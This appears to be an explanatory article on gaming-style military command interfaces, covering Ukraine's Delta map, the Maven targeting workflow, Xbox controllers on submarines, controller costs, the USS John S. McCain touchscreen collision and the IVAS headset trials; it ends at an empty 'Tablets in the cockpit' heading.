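# Gaming-style interfaces for military command and control, and how people decide quickly with them

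## What a gaming-style command interface is

A gaming-style interface is a set of military controls or displays that copies the hardware or conventions of video games and consumer software. Soldiers use such interfaces to steer drones, aim weapons, follow a battle on a live map and pass orders to one another. In June 2019, for example, the American arms maker Raytheon announced a new screen for Patriot air-defense missile crews that replaced a flat picture of lines and symbols with a three-dimensional view of radar and intercept arcs. According to C4ISRNET's *patriot missiles to receive game inspired interface upgrade* (2019), the appeal is that games have to be clear to hobbyists, who get no training and quit a game they can't read, while designers of professional displays can rely on training to make up for an obscure design.

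### One decision from start to finish

Command and control means directing forces by gathering information, making decisions, giving orders and checking the results. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) formally defines it as the exercise of authority by a designated commander over forces to accomplish a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) describes it more simply, for lay readers, as how the Defense Department makes operational decisions.

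The U.S. Air Force divides command and control into planning, preparing, executing and assessing. It describes the commander's part as a cycle of understanding the situation, picturing the desired end and a way to reach it, deciding, and directing others. It reserves "control" for authority and calls directing aircraft "battle management". Everyday usage uses "control" for both, which suits this subject because a general and a drone crew may be looking at the same map.

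*Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine*, in Báo Hà Tĩnh, describes a drone attack directed from an underground command post in eastern Ukraine, where soldiers watch live drone video. Green frames on the video mark Russian equipment, blue frames mark Ukrainian forces, and orange frames mark cases where the two are hard to tell apart. The frame around a running Russian soldier flashes red. The duty officer enters the soldier's coordinates into a computer, and a diamond appears on a map that every unit nearby can see. Minutes later, three attack drones are closing in. The first one misses. The officer sends the location and video of the strike to drone crews in two other units so they can continue pursuing the soldier.

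The map belongs to Delta, battlefield software that Ukrainians developed themselves. American targeting staff would break the same episode into six steps, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists as follows:

1. *Find.* A sensor detects something that might be a target. In the Ukrainian case this is the drone camera and the red frame.
2. *Fix.* Operators confirm what the thing is and where it is, precisely enough to attack it. The officer's coordinates belong to this step.
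3. *Track.* Sensors keep hold of the target. (On a display, a track is one detected object, such as an aircraft or vehicle, followed over time.) If the soldier disappears into a building, the crew may have to go back a step or two.
4. *Target.* Staff choose a weapon and an intended effect, check restrictions such as the no-strike list and the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval. This can be the longest step because it has so many requirements.
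5. *Engage.* Someone sends the order, and the person operating the weapon has to receive and understand it.
6. *Assess.* Sensors collect evidence of whether the attack had the intended effect. A miss may call for a second attempt.

The steps overlap in practice. An armed drone can find and fix a target with the same camera, almost at once.

Assessment also happens over longer periods, across thousands of missions, where it is easy to neglect. Until early 2026, Ukraine recorded its drone crews' confirmed kills but had no comparable record of their misses, as deputy defense minister Yuriy Myronenko explained in Military Times' *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026). Crews now log each mission's drone type, launch point, route and task in Mission Control, a new part of Delta. Commanders can therefore work out how often a drone or tactic succeeds, which they couldn't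 do from a count of successes alone.

### The device, the display and the flow

People use "gaming-style" for three separate things.

One element of a gaming-style command interface is the device the operator holds or wears, such as a gamepad, tablet or headset. According to Military Times' *‘Weaponized light’* (2026), the operator uses an Xbox controller to work Firefly, a laser that the contractor KBR is bringing to a Pentagon trial of base defense against drones.

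The display is usually a live map with icons that the user can select. It is modeled on the real-time strategy game, in which a player looks down on a landscape, selects units, gives them an order and watches them carry it out. Ukraine's Delta is the obvious current example. *Це те, що ми можемо покласти на стіл світові* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2024) likens it to Google's map with enemy trench lines in place of the streets. More than 200,000 military personnel use it, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*. It runs on a laptop, tablet or phone, according to UNN's *Defense Forces to receive DELTA combat digital ecosystem*, which reported the defense minister's 2025 order to introduce it at all levels of the forces.

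The last is a workflow in which software proposes and a person clicks to approve. The software is a decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends an action for a person to accept or reject. The point at which the person must approve is the confirmation step. All U.S. combatant commands use one such system, the Maven Smart System, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares candidate aircraft or weapons that software has ranked, orders the strike and watches its effects. In a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, the Pentagon's AI chief narrated the start of this sequence as "left click, right click, left click."

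Each of these can exist without the others. A pilot can fly a drone with a gamepad and never see a recommendation. Delta began as little more than a display, a digital map on which some people recorded Russian positions and others read them. The approval flow needs no special hardware. In *Special Report*, Rozouvan describes trials of the software behind Maven in which a soldier on the ground approved targeting information over a phone or tablet link.

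Real products tend to mix these kinds of interface. Firefly's software lists possible threats, so its operator uses a gamepad while working through the software's suggestions. Evidence about the controls then gets misapplied to the suggestions. If new operators learn the gamepad in an afternoon, that shows the gamepad is easy to learn, but it has no bearing on whether they will notice that the software has put a friendly helicopter at the top of the threat list.

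### Simulators, wargames and autonomous weapons

A command interface, a training simulator and a computer wargame can look identical on screen, but a click in a command interface turns a real drone or sends an order to a real crew.

A simulator uses imaginary forces for practice. The U.S. Army's OneSAF, for example, generates soldiers, tanks and helicopters for training. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) notes that even experienced soldiers need significant training to run OneSAF, so a simulator is not necessarily as easy to use as a game. OneSAF can also work with the Army's real command systems, so it may not be clear from the screen alone which kind of system a person is using.

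Staff officers use a wargame during planning to test a course of action (a proposed plan for a task, with its forces, routes and timing). They play it through move by move against what the enemy might do, looking for weaknesses. Kase and colleagues place this fourth in the Army's seven-step planning process, before the commander approves a plan and anyone writes the order. The whole process can take days or weeks. A gaming-style command interface is mostly used later, once the fighting has started and commanders have only minutes to decide.

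Gaming-style interfaces are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, find and attack targets that no person has picked. Firefly's software follows the drone and aims the beam by itself, but KBR's David Zoller told Military Times that a person still "decides not just when to fire, but also where to fire." Rozouvan reports, from conversations with representatives of the software company Palantir, that users can automate parts of its platform to the point where a person approves a target and the system makes every remaining connection from sensor to weapon. Removing that approval would make the system an autonomous weapon, so the formal difference can be a single tap on a screen. Whether that tap makes a practical difference depends on whether the person has the time, information and inclination to refuse.

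### What can go right or wrong in the operator's head

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have a vocabulary for this.

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is present, what it means and what it will probably do next. The U.S. Air Force identifies a prospective target in a similar way, establishing first whether the track is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of craft it is and, where possible, its intent. Commanders can have a full map and still have poor situation awareness. According to TechRadar, nobody verified entries well enough in Delta's early days, and inaccurate ones piled up until commanders found it hard to tell which of the reported Russian vehicles were really there.

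*Workload* is how much attention and effort a task takes. Firefly can engage only one drone at a time. When there is only one drone, the operator checks the camera, decides and fires. When there are ten, the operator uses the same buttons but must also judge which drone is most urgent, and keep revising that judgment while dealing with the first one.

*Supervisory control* means directing machines that do most of the moment-to-moment work themselves. *Army imagines automation as seamless as in a strategy game* (Atherton, 2018) describes a person giving a group of robots and sensors objectives but no specific targets, much as a player does in StarCraft. One speaker quoted in the article wanted a robot that could maneuver by itself in restricted terrain so that soldiers would not have to steer it. Remote control takes one person per machine, while a supervisor can direct several. The number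 of machines one person can direct before some sit waiting is called *fan-out*.

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice. For example, the software labels a tractor as an armored vehicle, and the operator approves a strike although the video plainly shows a tractor. In an error of omission, the operator misses something the software failed to flag. For example, a missile launcher is in full view at the edge of the picture, but the software draws no box around it, and the operator, who has come to search only inside boxes, overlooks it. The two errors need different remedies. A confirmation step gives the operator a chance to catch only the first, because in the second the software proposes nothing to confirm.

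*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice when following it would have been better. For example, an operator who once saw the software label a flock of birds as a drone might dismiss all its later alerts, including the correct ones.

*Calibrated trust* lies between the two. It means relying on a system only as much as its accuracy in the current conditions justifies. For example, an operator might readily accept the software's labels on a clear morning but check each one against the video in fog, knowing that fog makes the labels less accurate.

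The phrase "in the conditions at hand" matters in that definition. If a system gets 90 recommendations in 100 right and an operator rejects ten roughly at random, the operator accepts 90, the same number the system gets right. But on average, nine of the ten rejected recommendations are good, and nine of the ten bad ones are accepted. The operator makes the right decision 82 times in 100, compared with 90 if they had approved everything. We therefore can't tell much about people's trust in a machine from how often they agree with it, unless we also know which recommendations they rejected.

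### Speed against accuracy

Speed matters in this work because information goes out of date. Ukrainska Pravda reports that Ukrainian drone crews spent several nights hunting a Russian Tyulpan, a heavy self-propelled mortar. Twice they flew to a spot where it had reportedly been firing, and both times it had gone. On the third attempt, a drone got there in time.

But a judgment also depends on particular pieces of information, and each takes time to read. Suppose an operator has to check the camera image, the positions of friendly troops and a list of protected sites before approving a strike, and each takes five seconds. Cutting the time allowed from a minute to twenty seconds may not cause any more errors. Cutting it to ten leaves one of the three unread, and the operator has to guess what it contains. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off, in which errors rise once a person no longer has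 time to read the information the judgment needs. In practice the threshold is less sharp than in this example, because people start reading less carefully before they leave anything out.

Both pressures appear in American doctrine. The U.S. Air Force says the purpose of any decision cycle is to make decisions with "advantageous speed", but it warns in its targeting manual that a compressed cycle brings more risk, because staff have less time to coordinate and to keep friendly forces out of one another's way. The dangers it lists include friendly fire, harm to civilians and redundant attacks. Hurried planners may also give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack. Commanders have to weigh these risks against the chance of losing the target, or of losing their own troops while they wait. The warning is mainly about whole staffs, but one person at a screen can also run out of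 time to make a necessary check.

Whether a faster interface harms judgment depends on which delay it removes. In 2014, the Ukrainian volunteers who created Delta were flying reconnaissance drones for the artillery, and their sightings reached the guns through a chain of radio calls, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh. They built the software to remove that delay, and doing so made nobody's judgment worse. But an officer looking at an orange frame, which may hold a soldier from either side, needs time to judge which side the soldier is on.

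## Deciding whether to buy a commercial interface

Armed forces buy game controllers, phones and ready-made software because they expect to pay less, train people faster, use habits recruits already have, get updates sooner and replace many programs with one. Much of the evidence comes from the companies selling the equipment or the officials who chose it, and published measurements support few of the claimed savings.

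### The $38,000 handset and the $30 gamepad

On the U.S. Navy's Virginia-class submarines, cameras on two masts replace the periscope tube. The cameras turn through 360 degrees and show their pictures on large screens in the control room. Sailors originally aimed them with a helicopter-style stick. When the Navy asked junior officers and sailors what would improve their lives, they complained that the stick was heavy and clunky, according to Vergakis, in *Navy’s most advanced submarines will soon be using Xbox controllers*. The contractor Lockheed Martin then tried an Xbox 360 controller in its laboratory. The company said the old handgrip and imaging control panel cost about $38,000, while the controller cost less than $30. It also reported that sailors figured out the controller on their own within minutes, while the stick took hours of training. USS Colorado, which entered service in 2018,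 was the first submarine to get the controller.

The $38,000 and $30 prices cover different things. The $38,000 covered a handgrip and a panel, though the World Economic Forum (2018) gave the whole sum as the price of one joystick. The $30 covers the controller, but not the software that links it to the mast or the two years of testing that the Navy described. A submarine that already has the old panel also saves nothing on hardware until the panel needs replacing. The saving is only about 1/70,000 of the price of the submarine, which costs $2.6 billion according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Saved $38,000 with Xbox control*.

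Ease of replacement is a better argument for a commercial controller. Mark Eichenlaub, the assistant navigator of another Virginia-class submarine, told Vergakis that the old stick fits only Virginia-class submarines, whereas he could buy an Xbox controller at any game store in the world. This advantage lasts only while stores stock the controller. Microsoft stopped making the Xbox 360 console in 2016, before the Colorado joined the fleet, and a submarine serves for about three decades. A navy that chooses a retail controller therefore needs to stockpile spares or use software that accepts a different model.

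### Training time and old habits

The American company iRobot makes the PackBot, a tracked bomb-disposal robot. An iRobot manager told Business Insider that the first models had a "puck style controller" and that younger soldiers had to learn to use a large box with knobs. In February 2007 the company announced a model with a game-style hand controller that would cut training time, according to New Atlas' *iRobot introduces NexGen Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robot* (2007). By July it was calling young soldiers who played computer games "pre-trained PackBot operators", in a statement carried by Space War's *iRobot Receives New Military Orders 14 PackBot Robots* (2007).

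Soldiers still needed a course to operate the robot with a gaming controller. Harrington (2013), in *Maryland Army National Guard unit doesn't play games*, describes engineers who spent a drill weekend with a visiting training team to become certified operators. One private found the controls natural because they were a gaming controller. But basic PackBot training took only about a day and a half in 2006, before the controller changed. Comparing the two courses isn't a fair test of the controller, because the weekend also included door breaching and hand-to-hand fighting, and the courses may have taught different things. The comparison does suggest that steering was a small part of what operators had to learn. They also have to judge distance through a camera and know how to approach a bomb.

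Peter Singer, a fellow at the New America think tank, argues in Task & Purpose's *The US military will fight the next big war* for using an interface that recruits already know. Game companies spent millions of dollars developing an easy interface, he says, and then years teaching it to the same young people the military recruits. He acknowledges that the military will have to keep up if the next generation grows up with a different kind of controller.

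Gaming habits can also cause mistakes. A player who has pulled the right trigger thousands of times to shoot may, under stress, pull it on a robot where it closes the gripper. Familiar-looking controls can mislead a whole crew, as touchscreen steering did aboard the destroyer USS John S. McCain before its 2017 collision. There is little direct evidence about gaming habits. The closest is a U.S. Army experiment by Cheng (2025), in *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers*. Twenty soldiers tried eight controllers between them, using some to steer a robotic vehicle through an obstacle course and others to shoot at 20 stationary targets. For shooting, they preferred one controller but defeated the targets faster with another. The number of rounds they fired didn't differ significantly between controllers.

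Cheng didn't test whether gaming habits caused the mismatch, but the result suggests that a buyer who lets soldiers handle a few samples and orders their favorite may choose badly. A better trial would resemble the one in *Scalability of robotic controllers* (Pettitt, Redden and Carstens, 2008). Before any training, 15 soldiers rated how intuitive three controllers seemed. They then drove a PackBot robot with each one while the researchers recorded performance and workload.

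### Why forces also buy a rugged gamepad

Stars and Stripes reported in 2008 that researchers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were driving a seven-ton vehicle with adapted game controllers. In 2011, soldiers in Afghanistan were using an Xbox controller to operate a bomb-disposal robot. Several newer weapons instead use the Freedom of Movement Control Unit, which has a gamepad's thumbsticks, directional pad and side grips in a sealed military case. TechSpot describes one on a truck that uses a laser to detonate unexploded bombs on airfields. Another controls the Army's short-range air-defense vehicle, according to BGR's *Why Some U.S. Navy Submarines Use Xbox Controllers To Operate High-Tech Periscopes*.

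Forces have bought both consumer and rugged game-style controllers for two decades. Ultra Electronics' *Soldier Portable Controls* dates the manufacturer's first rugged model to 2004, a year before the Xbox 360 went on sale, which doesn't quite fit TechSpot's account of a gradual move away from consumer controllers. The place of use probably explains the choice better than the date does. A submarine's control room is dry, and a sailor can keep a spare controller in a drawer. On an open vehicle, the controller has to survive rain and dust, and the soldier holding it may be wearing gloves.

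The unit's specifications in Australian Defence Magazine match those conditions. Its standard sealing, rated IP65, keeps out dust and jets of water, and an optional IP67 version also survives brief immersion. The joysticks sense movement magnetically, so they have no electrical contacts to wear out. Buyers can add a sunlight-readable screen and assign the controls to suit the weapon.

These are design features, and they don't tell a buyer how much less often the unit fails. But the Army has met the underlying problem with other commercial equipment. After field tests of new communications gear in 2024 and 2025, it recommended strengthening and waterproofing the off-the-shelf kits for mud, mountains and dense forest, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal spending for Congress.)

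Tailoring the controller to each weapon loses some of the familiarity that justified using a gamepad. According to TechSpot, the button arrangements differ drastically between versions. A soldier who moves to another weapon keeps the thumbsticks but has to relearn the buttons.

### One program in place of many

The Air Force Research Laboratory began developing the Team Awareness Kit, a map application for Android phones, in 2010. It shows each user's position on everyone else's map and lets users mark objects, draw routes and send messages. Other developers can add functions as plug-ins, so a unit doesn't need a separate device for each job. The U.S. government owns the core software, so the commercial purchase is mostly the phones. The government also releases a civilian version, which police and firefighters use.

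Maven is a much larger product, and Palantir leads work on its software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, Defense One reported. A buyer can't tell from this rough estimate how many licenses the Pentagon canceled or how many people still use the old systems.

Maven has spread quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, another senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and linked the growth to the war with Iran. In March, however, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported just over 20,000 active users. That number may be older, or Mazol may have counted everyone with an account. In October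 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The headquarters of the Army's I Corps introduced it in six weeks, according to War Room (2026), an Army War College publication. This is good evidence of demand and quick adoption, but not of savings.

The Army is also trying to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). NGC2 consists of many programs behind one screen. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) counts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors.

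The interface is also a small part of the cost. GAO found that the Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, of which $215 million was for the applications that people use. Nearly $3 billion was for computing infrastructure and for radios, satellite links and other means of moving data. Equipping a single division costs over $1 billion, including software licenses. As of May 2026, the Army had not estimated NGC2's lifetime cost, so it was not yet known whether it would be cheaper than what it replaces. GAO recommended that the Army produce an estimate, and the Pentagon agreed.

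Old tools can be hard to retire, too. Axios reports that some soldiers in the Army's 2026 desert trial temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. Whiteboards are cheap, but a unit that keeps an older computer system as a backup has to maintain two systems and train people on both.

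### Updates and security

Commercial software can improve quickly once soldiers complain about it. An early version of the NGC2 tablet software required soldiers to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Axios reports that commanders pushed the vendors to change it, and soldiers can now log in just once.

How soon an update arrives also depends on the buyer. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), Stanley said that security approval to operate a system can take up to 18 months, though the Pentagon is looking for ways to shorten it. Someone also has to pay for the update and install it. In a separate review, GAO found that updating the software on all of the Army's remotely operated weapon stations could save over $130 million, but the Army has to carry out the update to get that saving.

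The first NGC2 prototype showed why slow approval has a purpose. Anduril, the defense company leading its development, was field-testing it eight weeks after winning the contract. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote in a memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. According to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2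 prototype*, Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Its partner, Palantir, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks. Collins (2025) reports that the Army "resolved" the risks, but Pomerleau reports that it "mitigated" several of them.

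Officials told Axios that by August 2026 the Army was scanning the code of every application and reviewing its risks before letting it into the system. During one test, monitoring tools detected odd behavior in an application and automatically quarantined it. These measures address the complaint about unassessed software, but they don't establish that each user can now see only what their clearance allows. The buyer of a similar system can check that by logging in as a junior user, trying to open a restricted file, and looking for the attempt in the log.

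### Dependence on one supplier

A supplier can leave a project, as Google did in 2018. It was the original technology partner on the project that produced Maven, and it withdrew after employees protested, according to Tom's Hardware. Palantir took over, but the Pentagon then had far less software and far fewer trained users to move than it does now. The ceiling on the Maven contract has since risen from $480 million to $1.3 billion, and a separate Army agreement, worth up to $10 billion, combined 75 Palantir contracts. Combining them simplifies buying but also makes Palantir harder to replace.

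For NGC2, the Army commissioned competing software prototypes from Anduril and Lockheed Martin. Officials told GAO that having more than one vendor encourages innovation and lets the Army revisit its choice. In June 2026, however, the Army picked Anduril, working with Palantir, to provide the common data layer that the applications draw on (Breaking Defense, 2026). In October, it awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026).

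The Army can replace one of 40 applications fairly easily, but replacing the layer beneath them could mean reconnecting all 40. Before signing a contract, a buyer should have a second company extract the data and run a working application on that data. Government ownership, as with the Team Awareness Kit, removes part of the dependence on a vendor, but the force still depends on the phone manufacturer.

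### A worked comparison of lifetime cost

Suppose a force needs 100 control stations for ten years and trains four new operators a year at each. It can keep buying a custom panel whose design is finished, or spend $1 million adapting its system to either kind of gamepad. The prices below for the custom panel and the retail gamepad come from the periscope case, and the other inputs are assumptions for illustration.

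| Cost per station over ten years | Custom panel | Retail gamepad | Rugged gamepad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | $38,000 (reported) | $30 (reported) | $5,000 (assumed) |
| Units used, including replacements (assumed) | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Hardware cost | $76,000 | $300 | $10,000 |
| Hours for each operator to learn the controls (assumed) | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Training 40 operators at $100 an hour (assumed) | $16,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
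| Share of adaptation and testing (assumed) | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$92,000** | **$12,300** | **$24,000** |

The retail gamepad is by far the cheapest option here, but that depends on the size of the order. With ten stations instead of 100, the $1 million adaptation cost comes to $100,000 per station. The retail gamepad then costs $102,300 per station and the rugged one $114,000, so the custom panel is cheapest.

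A station would have to break or wear out 400 retail gamepads in ten years, or one every nine days, before the rugged unit became cheaper. The case for the rugged unit therefore depends on the consequences of a controller failing in the middle of a fight, which this table does not cover.

Training matters more when buying software. The U.S. Army is developing an eight-hour hands-on course for Maven operators. If all 100,000 users took a course of that length, the training would total 800,000 hours, or $80 million at the same assumed rate of $100 an hour. Maven would recover that cost only if users avoided, on average, at least eight hours of training on the systems it replaced. Users who must stay trained on an old system as a backup would save no training time on that system.

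## Choosing the physical controls

Consumer controllers are cheaper and take less training, but the right control for a task also depends on what happens when the user looks away, wears thick gloves, rides in a moving vehicle or presses the wrong thing. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives detailed guidance on this in *Controls for Flightdeck Systems*, a draft guide to cockpit switches, knobs, touchscreens and voice commands. The guide doesn't cover the main flight controls. Its guidance is also relevant to trucks and ships, where gloves, vibration and interruptions cause the same problems.

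The table applies the FAA's concerns to four gaming-style devices, with an ordinary lever for comparison.

| Control | Feedback by touch | Visibility of the current setting | Gloves and motion | Chance of acting by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | The hand feels its position | Good, because it stays where the user left it | Good | Low if it is stiff or has a guard |
| Gamepad | Buttons click and sticks push back | Poor without a separate display | Good, though thick gloves can cover two buttons | Moderate, from bumps and old habits |
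| Fixed touchscreen | Very little | Good only if the designer makes it prominent | Gloves may not register, and vibration makes fingers miss | High, because a stray touch counts as a press |
| Tablet | Very little | Another page or menu may hide it | As for a touchscreen, and the tablet itself may move | High |
| Headset | None for voice or gaze commands | Always in view, but it may clutter the scene | Hands stay free, but noise drowns out speech and some users feel sick | Depends on how well it recognizes commands |

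A gamepad works better than a touchscreen when the user has to look elsewhere, because a thumb can find a stick by feel. But the sticks spring back to center, so the gamepad itself doesn't show the speed the user last ordered. A ship's throttle lever stays where it was set, so anyone on the bridge can see the ordered speed.

The mode, which determines what a control does, is often the hardest setting to see. On a robot, for example, the same thumbstick might drive the tracks in one mode and move the arm in another. Users can't tell which mode is active by feeling a switch click, because it can click even when the system does nothing. The FAA therefore advises designers not to rely on the click alone.

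### The collision of USS John S. McCain

In 2016, the destroyer USS John S. McCain received a bridge system that put steering and engine controls on touchscreens. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the ship's later collision for the news organization ProPublica, found that the system gave so many false steering alarms that the captain stopped trusting it.

At about 4:35 a.m. on August 21, 2017, after another false alarm near Singapore, he ordered the helmsman to switch the system to backup manual mode. This gave him more direct control but removed the normal safeguard, which required sailors at both stations to press buttons before steering passed from one to the other. Backup mode let one station take the steering by itself, so that sailors elsewhere could still save the ship if an attack destroyed the bridge.

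The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that at 5:19, in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to manage steering and speed at once. He ordered the helmsman to keep the steering and a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take the throttles at the next console.

The ship has two propeller shafts, and the crew had to transfer control of each one separately. The sailor supervising the pair used a drop-down menu to transfer the port (left) shaft. At 5:20:39, before he could transfer the other, the helmsman called out that he had lost steering. Someone had transferred the steering to the lee helm as well, so the helmsman's wheel still turned but no longer controlled the rudder.

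The equipment was working, but neither sailor realized that the lee helm had control of the steering. Each console displayed the name of the station in control in a small box, with green text only slightly larger than the type in an ordinary document. The ship had needed one to four degrees of right rudder to hold its course against the current, and without it the bow began to drift left.

The crew then finished transferring throttle control, but the two shafts had become unlinked, so each responded only to its own slider. An officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman slowed the port shaft and didn't notice that the starboard one was still set for about 20 knots. The McCain swung harder to the left, toward the tanker Alnic MC.

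An officer told sailors at a backup station in the stern to take the steering. Pressing the red button at either station, there or on the bridge, brought control to that station, but many of the crew believed that the bridge button sent control to the stern. The stern station took control at 5:23:01, and seconds later a sailor on the bridge pressed the button there and took it back. The rudder swung briefly left during these exchanges because the stern station was already set to 33 degrees left. The stern station regained control at 5:23:27 and sailors there tried to steer right, but the tanker struck 31 seconds later. Ten sailors died in a sleeping compartment that flooded in under a minute, and 48 others were injured.

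### What the investigators blamed

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the collision, put most of the blame on the Navy as an organization. Its report, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), identifies the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. It lists the backup mode and the crew's loss of situation awareness as contributing factors.

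The NTSB's 27 findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted, include one directly about the touchscreen. Its design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision." Several others concern people and preparation:

- *Procedures.* The written instructions on the bridge didn't explain how to transfer control between stations.
- *Training.* The Navy hadn't made sure that the crew could perform such a transfer. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching them had received an hour of instruction at most, as Miller and colleagues report.
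- *Fatigue.* The sailors on watch were acutely tired, particularly the lee helmsman.
- *Supervision.* Nobody was checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders, so nobody caught the mismatched throttles.

These causes are hard to separate. The NTSB concluded that the crew would probably have avoided the collision by pressing the override button on the bridge as soon as the helmsman reported the problem. With better training they might have pressed it, but with a clearer display they might not have needed to. Three sailors denied touching anything that could have moved the steering, and the system's logs showed no malfunction. The NTSB thought that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control of the steering. If so, that person did it without realizing it, and a design that allows this on a warship is unacceptable even if the crew is well rested.

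Splitting the work was sound, and the Navy later ordered every captain of a destroyer with this system to do it. But the McCain's captain did it without warning, close to other ships, with a crew that had hardly practiced the transfer.

### The return to physical throttles

Crews the Navy surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding office, called the touchscreen helm "just overly complex" and said throttles were probably the crews' top request. The NTSB, quoted by Task & Purpose, had also noted that physical throttles give "both immediate and tactile feedback."

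Levers would probably have exposed the mismatched shafts on the McCain, because one lever would have been visibly behind the other. They wouldn't have prevented the loss of steering, since the helmsman already had a physical wheel. A ship with levers still needs a large, obvious sign showing which station is in control.

The Navy planned its first installation aboard USS Ramage in summer 2020 and intended to refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years. In May 2023, sailors from USS Fitzgerald practiced with the new throttles in a Philadelphia laboratory because their own ship didn't have them yet, according to Sullivan's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (2023). The Navy had chosen Ted Stevens as the first destroyer to be built with them. The shipbuilder delivered that ship in late 2025, according to ASDNews' *HII Delivers Destroyer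 Ted Stevens (DDG 128) to US Navy* (2025). None of these accounts gives the number of completed refits.

The Navy has also begun introducing new government-owned steering software. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) reports that USS Delbert D. Black is the first destroyer to get it. The Navy wants the software to make its ships more alike, but older systems remain in service, and a trainer said that the new one looks and feels different from what crews know. Such differences matter when sailors change ships. The McCain's lee helmsman, for example, was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console.

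### Headsets and physical side effects

A headset can show a soldier a map while both hands stay on a rifle. The U.S. Army tried this with the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a Microsoft headset that displayed a map, a compass and the weapon sight's image over the soldier's view.

An infantry company tested the headset at Fort Bragg in 2022. The soldiers carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with their usual equipment, then used both on three live-fire ranges. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), found that the company did better on its missions with the usual equipment. On the range where soldiers maneuvered in pairs, they hit fewer targets with the headset and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, eyestrain or neck strain.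 The soldiers preferred their existing equipment and complained that the headset performed poorly in low light, limited their side vision and made it hard to tell friend from foe.

Three missions are too few to prove much about mission success. The shooting results are stronger evidence, because the soldiers used both kinds of equipment on the same range.

Of the soldiers who felt discomfort in the test, 80% said that it began within three hours, according to C4ISRNET's *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022). A half-hour demonstration is therefore too short to find out who will feel ill. The head of the testing office wanted the Army to fix the problems before issuing the headset widely, but he didn't call it a failure.

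Anduril has a $159 million contract for the successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, which would let soldiers give orders in ordinary speech, according to РБК-Україна's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*. The developers hope to add control by eye movement and light taps on the device. Analysts at the think tank RAND worry that radio messages and graphics will distract soldiers from their surroundings.

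Speech also adds a new kind of input error, the misheard order. The FAA notes that past helicopter projects allowed voice control only for optional functions or ones with little effect on safety. The CEO of Rivet, a competing company, wants to go further and have soldiers command an AI agent that in turn commands robots and drones (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). The soldier would then need to see how the agent had interpreted the order before the drones moved.

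Army Rangers have tested equipment from the first phase. According to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2*, Anduril's next version has a horizontal field of view almost 70% wider, and the company plans to supply hundreds of prototypes for tests from early 2027. The Army could choose a supplier in 2028. A wider view addresses one complaint about IVAS, but the Army will need long trials to learn whether fewer soldiers get sick.

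### Tablets in the cockpit

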